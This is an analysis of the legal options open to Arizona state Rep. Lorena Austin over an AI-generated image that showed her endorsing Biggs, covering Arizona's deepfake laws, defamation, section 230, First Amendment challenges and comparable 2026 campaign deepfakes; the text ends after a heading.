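The impersonation law applies to whoever publishes the image but doesn't define publication. Both activists posted it, so both could be defendants even if a third person made it. The law exempts platforms from claims over material that other people provide.

It does not exempt ordinary users who share an image. However, section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects users as well as platforms from being treated as the publisher of someone else's content, so a follower who only reposted the picture would have a strong defence. The activists could use the same defence if someone else made the image, but it would not cover a false caption they wrote themselves.

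Gomez reported that Austin threatened to sue Turning Point PAC, but a case against the committee would be harder. If the posts were paid advertisements, Austin could sue only the people or organisations that originated, ordered, placed or paid for them. There is no indication that they were. If they were ordinary posts, Austin would need evidence that the activists were acting for the committee, such as an employment contract or a message telling them to post the image.

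### What a court could do, and how fast

The impersonation law offers three kinds of relief, with different conditions:

| Relief | Standard of proof | Further conditions | Available to Austin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary declaration | Clear and convincing evidence | One of five, described below | Yes, if Austin was a candidate; doubtful otherwise |
| Permanent declaration | Preponderance of the evidence | None | Yes |
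| Injunction and damages | Clear and convincing evidence | A sexual or nude image that is also obscene by local standards; a plaintiff who is not a public figure; a publisher who knew it was fake, or who learned this and did not correct it within 21 days | No |

"Preponderance" means more likely than not, and "clear and convincing" means highly probable. Austin would therefore have needed stronger evidence for the quick, temporary ruling than for the slower, final one.

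For a preliminary declaration, a plaintiff must also meet one of these conditions:

- The plaintiff is a candidate, and the election for that office is within 180 days.
- The image is sexual or shows nudity.
- It shows the plaintiff committing a crime.
- Without a declaration, the plaintiff can expect significant hardship or lost work.
- Without a declaration, the plaintiff's reputation will suffer irreparable harm.

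The first news report on the posts appeared 56 days before the November election, so Austin would have met the election condition as a candidate. Someone who was not running would probably have had to argue irreparable harm. That would have been difficult because Austin had publicly denied the image and the activists' posts were gone by 18 September.

A judge must rule on a preliminary declaration within two court days of receiving the complaint and motion. If a judge had received Austin's papers on Thursday 10 September, the ruling would have been due on Monday 14 September. The publisher has a right to be heard first. The judge can still rule if the publisher does not appear, as long as Austin has sworn to the complaint and explained in a declaration why the publisher could not be found and served.

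Two days is not long to gather proof. The law's sponsor, state Rep. Alexander Kolodin, a Scottsdale Republican, discussed this problem in Fischer's *Arizona Gov. Hobbs signs law against 'deep fakes'*. He gave the example of a video that seemed to show a candidate with a prostitute on a beach in Thailand. Campaign workers could swear that the candidate had not been in Thailand, and a judge might accept that as enough. Other cases would need a technical expert, and Kolodin acknowledged that few campaigns have one on hand. "We've made it not so easy to do," he said.

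Austin's case is closer to the kind that needs an expert, because the picture has no known date or place and so nobody could supply an alibi. Austin could swear that they never posed with the sign, and an expert could explain what the AI-image detectors found and how often the detectors are wrong. That might well be enough for a permanent declaration. The outcome would be less certain under the higher standard, particularly if the activists argued that the person in the picture was nobody in particular.

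Deleting the posts would not have ended the claim, because the law applies once someone has published an image, whether or not it stays online. Even if Austin had won quickly, she could not have used the judge's preliminary findings to prove defamation, because those findings do not count later in the same case or in any other.

Under the enacted law, a plaintiff can get a court order or damages only if the image is sexual or nude and the person shown is not a public figure. Austin is a public figure, and the images were not sexual or nude, so Austin can get neither. Some accounts describe broader remedies. Fischer reported that people who are not politicians could seek damages and removal over images that show them committing a crime or that harm their finances or reputation. In the enacted text, those circumstances only help a plaintiff get a preliminary declaration.

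### Whether the disclosure law covered the posts

The disclosure law comes closer to a ban. It forbids a creator to make and distribute certain deepfakes of a candidate without an AI label. The known facts leave several of its requirements open:

| Requirement | Did the posts meet it? |
|---|---|
| Posted within 90 days before the election | Yes, 56 to 63 days before |
| Depicts a candidate on that election's ballot | Unknown whether Austin was on it |
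| The same person created and distributed it | Unknown who made it |
| That person knew it was false | Very likely, if the poster made it |
| Intent to injure the candidate's reputation | Doubtful |
| Calculated to make people think a real individual did something they did not | Likely, if the likeness was deliberate |
| No clear AI disclosure | Probably, since no account mentions one |
| Not satire or parody | Probably |

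#### Was Austin on the ballot?

The disclosure law could apply only if Austin was a candidate. The September reports on the images identify Austin as a lawmaker but do not establish whether Austin was one, which can easily be checked against the state's candidate list. All Arizona House seats are up for election every two years, so Austin's was on the November 2026 ballot. Austin had not reached the limit of four consecutive terms and could have run for re-election, but some legislators retire, seek another office or lose their primary, which in 2026 took place on 21 July. Biggs was on the ballot, but the picture did not falsely depict anything Biggs said or did.

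#### Was the image meant to injure Austin?

The law requires that the deepfake depict a candidate with "the intent to injure the reputation of the candidate". The AGORA database's summary of the law omits this requirement, which may defeat a complaint. The Austin image was obviously meant to help Biggs by suggesting that he had support among Democrats. Its maker may not have cared about Austin's reputation, or may have thought that supporting Biggs would reflect well on Austin.

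Austin could answer that a progressive legislator's reputation among Democrats matters a great deal, and that anyone who knew enough to copy Austin's face would have known that an endorsement of Biggs would damage that reputation. That shows the harm was foreseeable, but the law requires intent, and a court could easily find that the harm was a side effect. Messages in which the activists joked about embarrassing Austin would be evidence of intent, but no such messages are public.

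The requirement makes the law a poor fit for false endorsements in general. A deepfake endorsement is usually meant to help the person endorsed, even though it may lose the candidate shown giving it as many votes as a deepfake plainly meant to hurt them, such as one of them taking a bribe.

#### Makers, sharers and sponsors

The law applies only to a "creator" who creates and distributes a deepfake. A creator is a person who uses AI or other digital technology to generate synthetic media, and the term excludes the companies that provide the technology. Someone who shares an image that another person created does not break the law, even if they know it is fake.

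That leaves a gap if the activists received the picture from somebody else, because they would have distributed it without creating it. A court would then have to decide whether the picture's maker distributed it by sending it privately to two people.

Paying for a deepfake is not enough to break the law either. The Senate's earlier text, in the Arizona Legislature's records, applied to a creator who would "sponsor or create and distribute" a deepfake, but the enacted law omits "sponsor". The Arizona Legislature's (2024) summary of the House's amended version still describes a ban on "creating, sponsoring or distributing". Relying on that summary would overstate the activists' legal risk, because its wording would cover far more people than the law does, including many who shared the image and possibly Turning Point PAC.

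#### Was it a deepfake of the Democratic Party?

The word "Demócratas" on the sign does not matter under the enacted law. The Senate's version of the bill also covered deepfakes of a political party on the ballot, and the activists' picture might have tested what that meant. A House committee removed parties, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1359*, which lists the committee's amendments. The law now covers only candidates, and it defines synthetic media by an individual's appearance, speech or conduct. A party's name on a sign in a generated picture does not depict an individual. The impersonation law protects a person's likeness or voice, so it does not help the party either.

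#### What label would have been enough?

A creator can avoid liability with a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure that tells a reasonable person the media includes AI-generated content. The law sets no wording or minimum size for the disclosure, unlike Arizona's rule for the funder's name on political signs. A line such as "This image was made with AI" across the picture should be enough, but a watermark that viewers cannot see would not be.

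A generator's visible logo is harder to judge as a disclosure. Arizona Capitol Times suggested that the marks Gemini and Grok add automatically are convenient for candidates who use AI. But viewers can learn from a small corner logo that an image is artificial only if they notice it and know what it stands for. No Arizona court is known to have decided whether such a logo is enough.

#### The penalty and who collects it

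The Senate's bill was much harsher. It would have made a violation a misdemeanour, or a felony if it was a repeat offence within five years or was meant to cause violence. It would also have let a candidate ask a court to stop publication. The House replaced the criminal penalties with a civil penalty for each day that the deepfake circulates without a label. The final text has no provision for stopping publication.

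Arizona Capitol Times puts the penalty at $10 a day. The Austin posts were online for 18 days at most, so at that rate a creator could owe at most about $180 per post. Leaving an unlabelled deepfake online for the whole 90 days would cost $900.

The law does not specify who enforces it. Arizona Capitol Times reported that a candidate can ask a judge to intervene, though the law sets out no procedure for this. The Arizona Attorney General's *Protecting Arizona Voters From AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2024), a guide for voters, tells people to report election deepfakes to the Secretary of State's Office. The office received complaints about the printed "Democrats for Biggs" signs but is not known to have received one about the image of Austin.

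### Joseph Chaplik's lawsuit

Joseph Chaplik, a former Republican state representative running for Congress in Arizona's 1st District, had already sued under both laws. On 9 July 2026, he filed suit against a Virginia-based super PAC called Conservatives for Effective Government and its treasurer, Chris Marston. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but it cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. The introduced version of the Arizona Legislature's *candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief* shows that Chaplik co-sponsored the impersonation law.

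The suit concerned two kinds of advertising, according to Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC’s attack ads*. A 19-second video claimed that Chaplik had voted against "combating child sexual abuse images". He had voted against an early version of a 2025 bill on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but for the final version. This part of the suit was about defamation because the alleged falsehood was in the video's words.

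The AI claims were about billboards and street signs that showed an AI-generated image of Chaplik in front of an empty office building, wearing a "Worker Power" T-shirt with a black fist. Beside the image was a slogan calling him a job killer. The signs did not disclose the use of AI. Chaplik argued that reasonable viewers would think the image really represented him, and that the group meant to deceive voters into believing he favoured unions and destroyed jobs.

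Neither the group nor Marston responded to Phoenix New Times, so their defence is not public. Less than a week before the 21 July primary, the newspaper reported that the court had not held or scheduled a hearing. Chaplik lost the nomination to Jay Feely, and no later ruling is known. Neither the newspaper nor Gregg Leslie of the First Amendment Clinic could find an earlier case that cited either AI law, so it is unclear how an Arizona judge would interpret the terms Austin's case depends on.

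Chaplik's case is stronger than Austin's in some ways. The signs named Chaplik, so there was no dispute about whom the picture was meant to show. The super PAC paid for the signs, so it is a proper defendant under the impersonation law. The signs attacked Chaplik, so a judge could readily infer an intent to injure his reputation. The timing also fits the disclosure law, because Chaplik complained about the signs at a debate in late June, less than a month before the primary.

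The impersonation law excludes criticism, however, and the super PAC could use that defence more convincingly than the Turning Point activists because its sign urged voters to reject "Job Killer Joe Chaplik". The group could also say that viewers would take the T-shirt and the deserted building as a cartoonish way of making its point. The Austin image contains no visible criticism of anyone and works only if viewers think Austin really posed.

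Chaplik also asked for damages and an order to stop the advertising. He cannot get either under the AI laws over these signs, because he was a public figure, the picture was not sexual, and the disclosure law provides only the daily penalty. Those requests had to rest on defamation or another claim. Leslie thought that an order against political advertising would be rare and that Chaplik might mainly want to publicize his side.

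### The choice of declarations over removal

Kolodin had something close to publicity in mind for the impersonation law. In Dorman's *AZ lawmaker proposes how candidates deal with deepfakes*, Kolodin imagined a candidate showing reporters a court order and telling them to stop reporting that the person in the picture was real. A declaration could likewise have given editors grounds to state as fact that the images in Austin's case were deepfakes. The headline on Rummel and Barchenger's report did not state this as fact.

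Kolodin gave Fischer several reasons for not going further. He did not want judges to order speech removed after only two days of proceedings. He said an order would also be hard to enforce against someone outside Arizona, whereas a declaration works without the publisher's cooperation. He also preferred to start with the mildest remedy and let the Legislature revisit the issue if that failed. Courts have since struck down deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds (Axios, *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*, 2026), which gives his caution some support.

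Another of Kolodin's reasons, that a declaration spares judges from deciding whether a fake is really satire, is less convincing. The law's definition of digital impersonation excludes satire, so a judge must decide that question before issuing a declaration. A declaration does make a mistake less harmful, because wrongly labelled satire stays online.

Critics think the remedies are too weak to discourage anyone. Arizona Capitol Times wrote in May 2026 that people targeted by AI content had "little legal recourse". An earlier article in the paper described a six-second deepfake from October 2025, in which Hobbs seemed to promise that voters would not recognise Arizona by the end of another term. The video drew more than 10,000 views after a Republican state senator, Wendy Rogers, reposted it. The newspaper concluded that it broke neither law. The election was more than a year away, so the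 disclosure law's 90-day window had not begun.

Priya Sundareshan, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, doubted that the laws would deter such videos. She had introduced her own deepfake bill, which never received a hearing. Kolodin replied that nobody had needed to use his law in 2024 and that legislators should wait to see how things developed. The law may have gone unused because deepfakes were rare that year, as the Secretary of State's security chief recalled, or because few victims thought a declaration was worth the trouble.

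Senate Bill 1078, a tougher measure also from 2024, would have made it a felony to impersonate someone with computer-generated images in order to defraud or harass them, according to Ventura in *The Current State of Deepfake Laws in Arizona*. It died when the session ended before the Senate approved the final version. Even that bill might not have covered the Austin image, since a prosecutor would have had to show that the activists wanted to defraud or harass someone rather than win votes for Biggs.

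Chris McIsaac, a researcher at the R Street Institute think tank, told Arizona Capitol Times that legislation was the wrong tool and that campaigns should focus on answering fakes quickly. Austin did so, and their denial was in the news by 8 September, before a judge could have ruled on a complaint filed that day.

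## Could Austin win a lawsuit, and can a state forbid such images?

No lawsuit by Austin had become public by early December 2026. Outside the deepfake laws, defamation would be Austin's best claim, but it would be hard to win because courts hesitate to treat support for a major party's candidate as a disgrace. Arizona's highest court has largely barred public officials from bringing "false light" claims, and a claim over the use of Austin's likeness would be nearly untested. States that tried to forbid political deepfakes have mostly lost in court, and a federal judge in Montana has cast doubt on laws that only require a label.

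### What became of the threat

Austin threatened to sue in early September. No demand letter, court filing or settlement has surfaced since, and Swarner mentioned no suit in the Copper Courier item of 30 September. Two days later, the Axios survey *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) described disputes in Wisconsin, Texas and North Carolina without naming Austin. But it linked to a 14 September story from Axios's Mesa edition about a possible test of Arizona's deepfake law in the East Valley, the suburbs that include Austin's district. If that story was about Austin, a suit was still only a possibility when it was published.

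Austin may have sent a letter or settled privately without leaving a public record. They may also have decided that the threat had worked once the posts came down. A suit, unlike a denial, would still let Austin's lawyers demand documents. The lawyers could ask the activists where the picture came from and seek the account records of whoever generated it.

Arizona allows one year to sue for libel, so Austin has until early September 2027. The deadline under the state's impersonation law is a year later.

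### Defamation

A defamatory statement is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a picture can count as one. In *Godbehere v. Phoenix Newspapers* (1989), the Arizona Supreme Court described a defamatory publication as one that brings a person into "disrepute, contempt, or ridicule" or impeaches their honesty, integrity, virtue or reputation. Austin would also have to show that viewers took the figure to be Austin. As a public official, Austin would have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court imposed the actual malice requirement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

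Most officials who sue newspapers lose because they can't prove actual malice, since reporters usually believe what they print. It would be easier to prove against the maker of a deepfake, because someone who asks a generator for a picture of a real legislator holding a sign knows that the legislator never held it. The maker's only good defense would be that they had asked for an invented Democrat and had never heard of Austin.

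Austin would have a harder time winning against the activists if someone else made the image, because failing to check a picture is not legally reckless. Austin would need evidence that they seriously doubted the image was real, such as a message asking about it. Austin's later denial would not count against the original posts, because the test is what a publisher believed when publishing.

Damage to reputation is the weakest part of Austin's case. Endorsing Biggs was lawful, and a large share of Arizona's voters supported him. A judge who ruled that endorsing him was disgraceful would come close to ruling that one party's supporters are disreputable. A Republican falsely shown with a Hobbs sign might then sue on the same grounds.

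Austin could avoid that problem by arguing that the image made them look dishonest. They had accused Republicans of building homophobia into the party's platform, so an endorsement of Biggs would suggest that Austin didn't mean it. The US Supreme Court gave this kind of argument some support in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about quotations that a journalist had allegedly invented. It recognised that a made-up quotation can injure a person by attributing to them an attitude they don't hold.

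Even so, only viewers who knew Austin's politics would see the hypocrisy. Arizona courts distinguish libel that is damaging on its face from libel that is damaging only when the reader knows other facts, and for the second kind a plaintiff normally has to prove a specific financial loss. Lost campaign donations might qualify, though no report mentions any. Swarner's wording hints that a caption may have called Austin a progressive lawmaker, which would help Austin's case because the post would then supply the missing fact.

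Arizona judges will also end weak cases over campaign speech before trial. In *Rogers v. Mroz* (2022), the state Supreme Court rejected a modelling agency owner's claims over a radio advertisement by Wendy Rogers, the Republican who later reposted the deepfake of Hobbs. The advertisement attacked Rogers's primary opponent over his work for the agency.

### False light

False light is a privacy claim for people whom a publication misrepresents in a highly offensive way, even if it doesn't harm their reputation. It looks like a better fit for Austin, whose main complaint is being falsely shown as a Biggs supporter, not that Biggs's supporters are disreputable.

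*Godbehere* is an obstacle to a false light claim by Austin. In that case, a former Maricopa County sheriff, with deputies and other employees of the office, sued over more than 50 newspaper articles, editorials and columns that accused them of offences including staged drug arrests and police brutality. The Arizona Supreme Court recognised false light as a separate claim but held that public officials cannot bring one over publications about their public life or duties. The court wanted people to be able to criticise officials freely, though officials can still sue for defamation.

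Austin could reply that endorsing a candidate is not an official act like voting on a bill. But the ruling also covers an official's "public life", and a legislator's endorsement matters to voters mostly because of the office. The caption would help Austin prove defamation, but it would weaken this claim by tying the picture to their office. *Godbehere* leaves room for officials to sue over false portrayals of their private lives if they can prove actual malice, but a campaign sign has little to do with private life.

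### Misuse of likeness

Gomez reported that Austin threatened to sue over the misuse of their identity. That sounds most like a claim for appropriation of likeness, which Arizona courts recognise although no general statute creates it. In *Pooley v. National Hole-in-One Association* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona let a professional golfer sue a company that had used his name and footage of him in a promotional video. The plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity without consent and to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and that this caused an injury.

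Austin would need the last two words of that quotation, because the activists sold nothing but used a Democrat's face to win votes. Austin would have to prove only that someone used the face without permission, not that the endorsement was shameful.

Nearly all political speech uses politicians' names and faces without consent. If that were enough for a lawsuit, a senator could block every critical advertisement, so courts generally exempt news and commentary. Austin would answer that the image used them as an endorser and was not commentary about them. That distinction is sensible, but no known Arizona decision has applied it to a campaign.

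Politicians have made similar demands before without putting them to a judge:

- Kari Lake, a Republican running for the US Senate, sent the Arizona Agenda a letter in 2024 after the newsletter made a deepfake of her to teach readers how to spot one. The Hill's *Arizona newsletter makes Kari Lake deepfake* reports that the letter objected to the use of her "name, image, and likeness". It arrived less than six hours after publication, according to Arizona Agenda's *The Free Agenda*, and the newsletter answered it with mockery.
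- President Trump's lawyer wrote in January 2026 to Brandon Herrera, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, over a mailer with Trump's picture on it. Trump had endorsed Herrera's opponent, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The complaint was in substance about a false endorsement, and it did not depend on AI.

DeAndrea Salvador, a Democratic state senator in North Carolina, filed a federal suit against several companies in August 2025, according to Route Fifty's *North Carolina lawmaker sues over AI-generated ad campaign* (2025). Axios' *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad* (2025) reports that an advertisement for a Brazilian scheme to help people buy Whirlpool appliances had used footage of her 2018 TED talk and added a line in an imitation of her voice. Salvador has an easier case than Austin would, because the advertisement promoted products and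 made no political argument, so her being an elected official matters much less.

### The maker, the posters and the platform

Whoever made the image is the best defendant on every claim but may be impossible to identify without a lawsuit. The two activists are the next best, because they posted it on their own accounts. A claim against Turning Point PAC would need evidence that the activists were acting for it, and no public evidence would support one against the Biggs campaign.

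Austin could not realistically sue the platform. Defamation and false light claims both depend on treating the defendant as a publisher, which section 230 forbids for material that someone else provided. A service generally keeps this protection even if it leaves a post up after a complaint. Congress wanted services to be able to host and moderate millions of messages without being liable for each one.

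Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property that arguably covers likeness claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about this. The Ninth Circuit, which includes Arizona, held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception covers only federal intellectual property, so a claim under Arizona law would fail. The outcome would be less certain if the platform's own image generator had produced the picture. The company might then count as one of its creators, and section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content it helped create.

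### The constitutional argument

Section 230 protects platforms regardless of what they host. The First Amendment protects the activists too, and it limits how a state can act against them even when their posts are false.

The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied about having received the Medal of Honor, and federal prosecutors charged him under a law that made such lies a crime. Six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down. Four of them rejected any general exception for false speech and said that the government could have exposed liars with a public list of medal winners. The other two, Justices Breyer and Kagan, applied a less strict test. Breyer thought that political lies can do harm by changing votes, but that prosecuting them is especially dangerous because a prosecution can change votes too.

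Challengers now use this reasoning against deepfake laws. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, argued in an August complaint against New Mexico's law that speech loses protection only in a few traditional categories, and that "falsity is not one of these categories". The complaint accepts that defamation is. A state can therefore let Austin sue over an image that meets the test for defamation, but it has much less freedom to punish an image just for being untrue.

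States answer that a deepfake is more than a lie. Alvarez lied about himself, whereas the Austin image attributed a political position to someone else. The *Alvarez* decision left laws against impersonating federal officers in place, and a state can argue that a forged endorsement is more like impersonation than boasting. Voters can discount a false claim about a politician by considering who made it, but they lose that check when a forged statement appears to come from the politician.

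A Minnesota law that does not concern AI shows that this argument can succeed. It bans written campaign material that claims a person's endorsement without their written permission, and separately bans false claims of support from parties and other organisations. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the second ban in *Linert v. MacDonald* (2017), which concerned a judicial candidate's claim of party endorsement. The federal appeals court for the region had earlier struck down Minnesota's much wider ban on false statements about ballot questions. A rule against fake endorsements would cover the Austin image without making officials judge whether everything said in a campaign is true.

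### How the deepfake laws have fared

About 31 states regulate political deepfakes and at least 28 of those require disclosure, according to a count that Axios's Walker takes from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Challenges to five of the laws have produced these rulings:

| Law | What it does | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove reported deepfakes of candidates near elections | Struck down, August 2025 |
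| California AB 2839 | Lets people sue those who spread "materially deceptive" election content | Blocked, October 2024; struck down, August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans reckless distribution of deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Montana's disclosure law | Requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that use AI | Enforcement restricted, September 2026 |
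| Minnesota's deepfake law | Makes it a crime to spread some deepfakes before an election | Injunction refused, January 2025 |

Federal judge John Mendez issued both California rulings, but on different grounds. Elon Musk's company X Corp. was among the challengers to AB 2655, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. Mendez held that section 230 overrode the law, without deciding the free-speech question. The Washington Stand's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Deepfake Law* (2025) mistakenly links that ruling to AB 2839, which Mendez struck down more than three weeks later.

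The AB 2839 case, *Kohls v Bonta*, is the relevant one for people who post images. Christopher Kohls made a parody video with altered audio of then-Vice President Kamala Harris, and California's governor demanded a law in response. Mendez wrote in the first ruling that most of the law acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel", Fortune (2024) reported. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told The Washington Times (2024) that the judge seemed "very skeptical" of restricting even knowing falsehoods in campaigns.

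In the final ruling, Mendez found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. That triggered strict scrutiny, under which a state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that California had less restrictive options, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). The law allowed parody only with a label as large as the largest text in the video. On Kohls's video, that label would have filled the screen. No appeals court is known to have reversed either California ruling.

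Hawaii lost for similar reasons in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Its law applied to media that risked harming a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects" or changing how people voted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Changing how people vote is the purpose of nearly all campaign speech. Judge Shanlyn Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

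The Montana case is a closer warning for Arizona because Montana's law required only a disclaimer. A political committee accused of breaking the law challenged it in federal court, and Judge Susan Watters ruled in the committee's favour, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The challengers objected in their complaint, quoted by Kiowa County Press, that the law exempted news organisations: "Institutional media may traffic in deepfakes; independent political speakers may not." The ruling is preliminary. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes a finding that the law probably violates the Constitution.

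Minnesota's law would fit the Austin image better than Arizona's does. It covers a deepfake of any individual, made without consent, that the publisher intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. A fake endorsement meant to help Biggs would meet the second condition. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged the law in 2024. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it, because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside it and Franson had waited too long to sue. The appeals court upheld her refusal.

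X Corp. filed a separate suit against the Minnesota law in April 2025, relying on both the First Amendment and section 230. No court is known to have ruled in either Minnesota case on whether the law violates free speech, so the fact that it still stands does not mean a court has found it constitutional.

Arizona's two statutes have some advantages over the laws that courts have blocked. They exempt satire outright, and a court declaration under the impersonation law doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Ventura thought the Arizona laws were probably narrow enough to survive but called the question uncertain. The later rulings make that forecast look optimistic for the disclosure law, which, like the blocked laws, singles out speech by its content. Trial court rulings in California, Hawaii and Montana don't bind a judge in Arizona, but all four states are in the Ninth Circuit, so an appeal from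 any of the three could produce a precedent that does.

### The Kipp and Cooke disputes

Two other Democrats took deepfake complaints further than Austin is known to have, one relying on a state deepfake law and the other mainly on defamation.

Cathy Kipp, a Colorado state senator, filed a complaint on 5 August 2026 against the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank. Its 45-second video showed an AI version of Kipp as a grocery clerk who refuses to give a customer change and says the money will fund education. The think tank opposed Proposition NN, a tax measure that Kipp had sponsored. Wilson (2026) reported in *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* that a small notice appeared for about three seconds. It said the content was AI-generated "because who gets a human cashier these days?"

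Colorado requires a clear label on deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before a general election, and Kipp filed on the first day of that period. She was one of the sponsors of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024), which created the requirement.

The state's Elections Division took up the complaint and argued that the video was political advocacy, not a parody of anything Kipp had said or done. Hearing officer Macon Cowles dismissed the case in November, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). Cowles agreed that the notice was too small and too brief, but the law exempts satire and parody without defining them, and he decided the video qualified. Voters had already approved Proposition NN by the time he ruled, and Kipp cannot refile.

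The ruling was based on an exemption and did not strike down the law. It would help the Turning Point activists very little. The image of a senator keeping a shopper's change at a cash register is a joke about a tax policy, and the Austin image has no comparable joke.

Rebecca Cooke's dispute is closer to a defamation case. Cooke is the Democratic candidate for a US House seat in western Wisconsin. On 30 September, her lawyers wrote to her opponent, Republican Representative Derrick Van Orden. Axios's Walker reported that the letter singled out an August post in which an AI-generated Cooke says that she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Epperson (2026) reports in *Cooke calls Van Orden’s AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action* that her lawyers thought the videos met the legal standard for defamation.

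They had few other legal grounds. Wisconsin restricts deepfakes in political messages, but the letter acknowledged that the law "does not apply to federal candidates" and accused Van Orden of violating the law's spirit, according to Walker (2026) in *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*, a Truthout report. Van Orden responded with an AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". No lawsuit is known to have followed.

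Cooke has a much stronger claim of reputational damage than Austin, because an admission of corruption is disgraceful whatever the audience's politics. But Van Orden could more easily argue that nobody took the video literally, since politicians do not announce that they plan to be corrupt. The picture in Austin's case was believable because it showed something so ordinary, but for the same reason a court might find that it did Austin no serious harm.

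## How does the image compare with other AI images in the 2026 campaigns?

Most of the AI images that made news in 2026, including the videos that Kipp and Cooke complained about, attacked the person they showed. The image of Austin instead used a Democrat's face to make a Republican look popular. Other candidates, including at least one Democrat, also published AI pictures of made-up supporters, but mostly with strangers' faces.

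### What the images falsify

A political AI image usually falsifies one of three things:

- An opponent's words or acts, to make the opponent look bad.
- A candidate's own setting, such as a meeting the candidate never attended.
- The existence of supporters, by showing people who do not back the candidate or who are not real.

These can overlap. A picture of a candidate in an invented crowd falsifies both the setting and the support.

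The Austin image falsely implies that a group of Democrats supports Biggs and that state Rep. Lorena Austin belongs to it. An image of an invented Democrat would have implied only the first.

An attack advertisement works only if viewers recognise its target, but the Austin image could help Biggs with viewers who had never heard of Austin, as long as they took the person for a Democrat. An attack can also work even when it is obviously fake, because viewers still understand a caricature's criticism. A picture of a supporter does little for a candidate once viewers know the support is invented, so its maker has much more reason to leave off an AI label.

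### The attacks on James Talarico

Some of the year's most elaborate AI advertisements targeted Talarico, the Texas Senate nominee. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, published one in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out posts that the real Talarico had written on X, according to Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, a PolitiFact article.

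In June, a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity released six more advertisements over several days. One showed Talarico dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and singing about transgender children. Another showed him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". The advertisements appeared on screens roughly 1.4 million times on Facebook, a count that could include repeat views by the same person.

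Some of these advertisements distorted things Talarico had said. He had described the ideal southern border as having a giant welcome mat and "a lock on the door". One advertisement showed him rolling out the mat for armed, tattooed men and left out the lock. The song was further from the truth. It suggested he wanted to change the gender of everyone's children, but he had said in an interview that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

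Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, also used an AI-generated Talarico, which wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded, "They are lying about a candidate in this race" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

A voter could check the border advertisement against Talarico's full sentence, but there is no known remark by Austin to compare the Biggs sign with.

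Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the March and June advertisements fell outside the ban. An image posted in early September, like the one of Austin, would also have fallen outside it.

On 9 June, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, posted a picture of what looked like a female Talarico. In this case there was good technical evidence of how the image was made. Tuquero reports that a check with Google's Gemini indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it.

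### A Democrat as an insult or a recommendation

Paxton had also used AI against a fellow Republican. In January, while challenging Senator John Cornyn for the nomination, he shared a video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Dallas. The video looked like animation and ended with an AI disclaimer, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Paxton wrote in the caption that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". The New York Times described other advertisements that put opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

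The Austin image also linked a Democrat with a Republican, but for the opposite purpose. Claiming that a candidate is friends with a Democrat is an attack in a Republican primary, but it can help him in a general election in a closely divided state because it suggests that he appeals to people outside his party.

### What Arizona candidates made

Several Arizona politicians were using AI by May 2026, four months before the Austin posts. Pictures posted by Walt Blackman, a Republican state representative from Snowflake, were the most similar to the Austin image. They seemed to show him meeting constituents or border patrol agents, but on closer inspection the man did not really look like Blackman, and a shop sign behind one group read "mercnatile". Arizona Capitol Times reported that none of the posts disclosed the use of AI.

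Blackman's pictures misrepresented where he was and, to a lesser degree, how much support he had, since viewers would think that people had come to meet him. The newspaper thought a court challenge was unlikely because Blackman was the only real person shown. The Biggs picture became a public dispute largely because Austin, unlike the invented constituents in Blackman's pictures, could complain.

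Other Arizona Republicans used AI to attack people:

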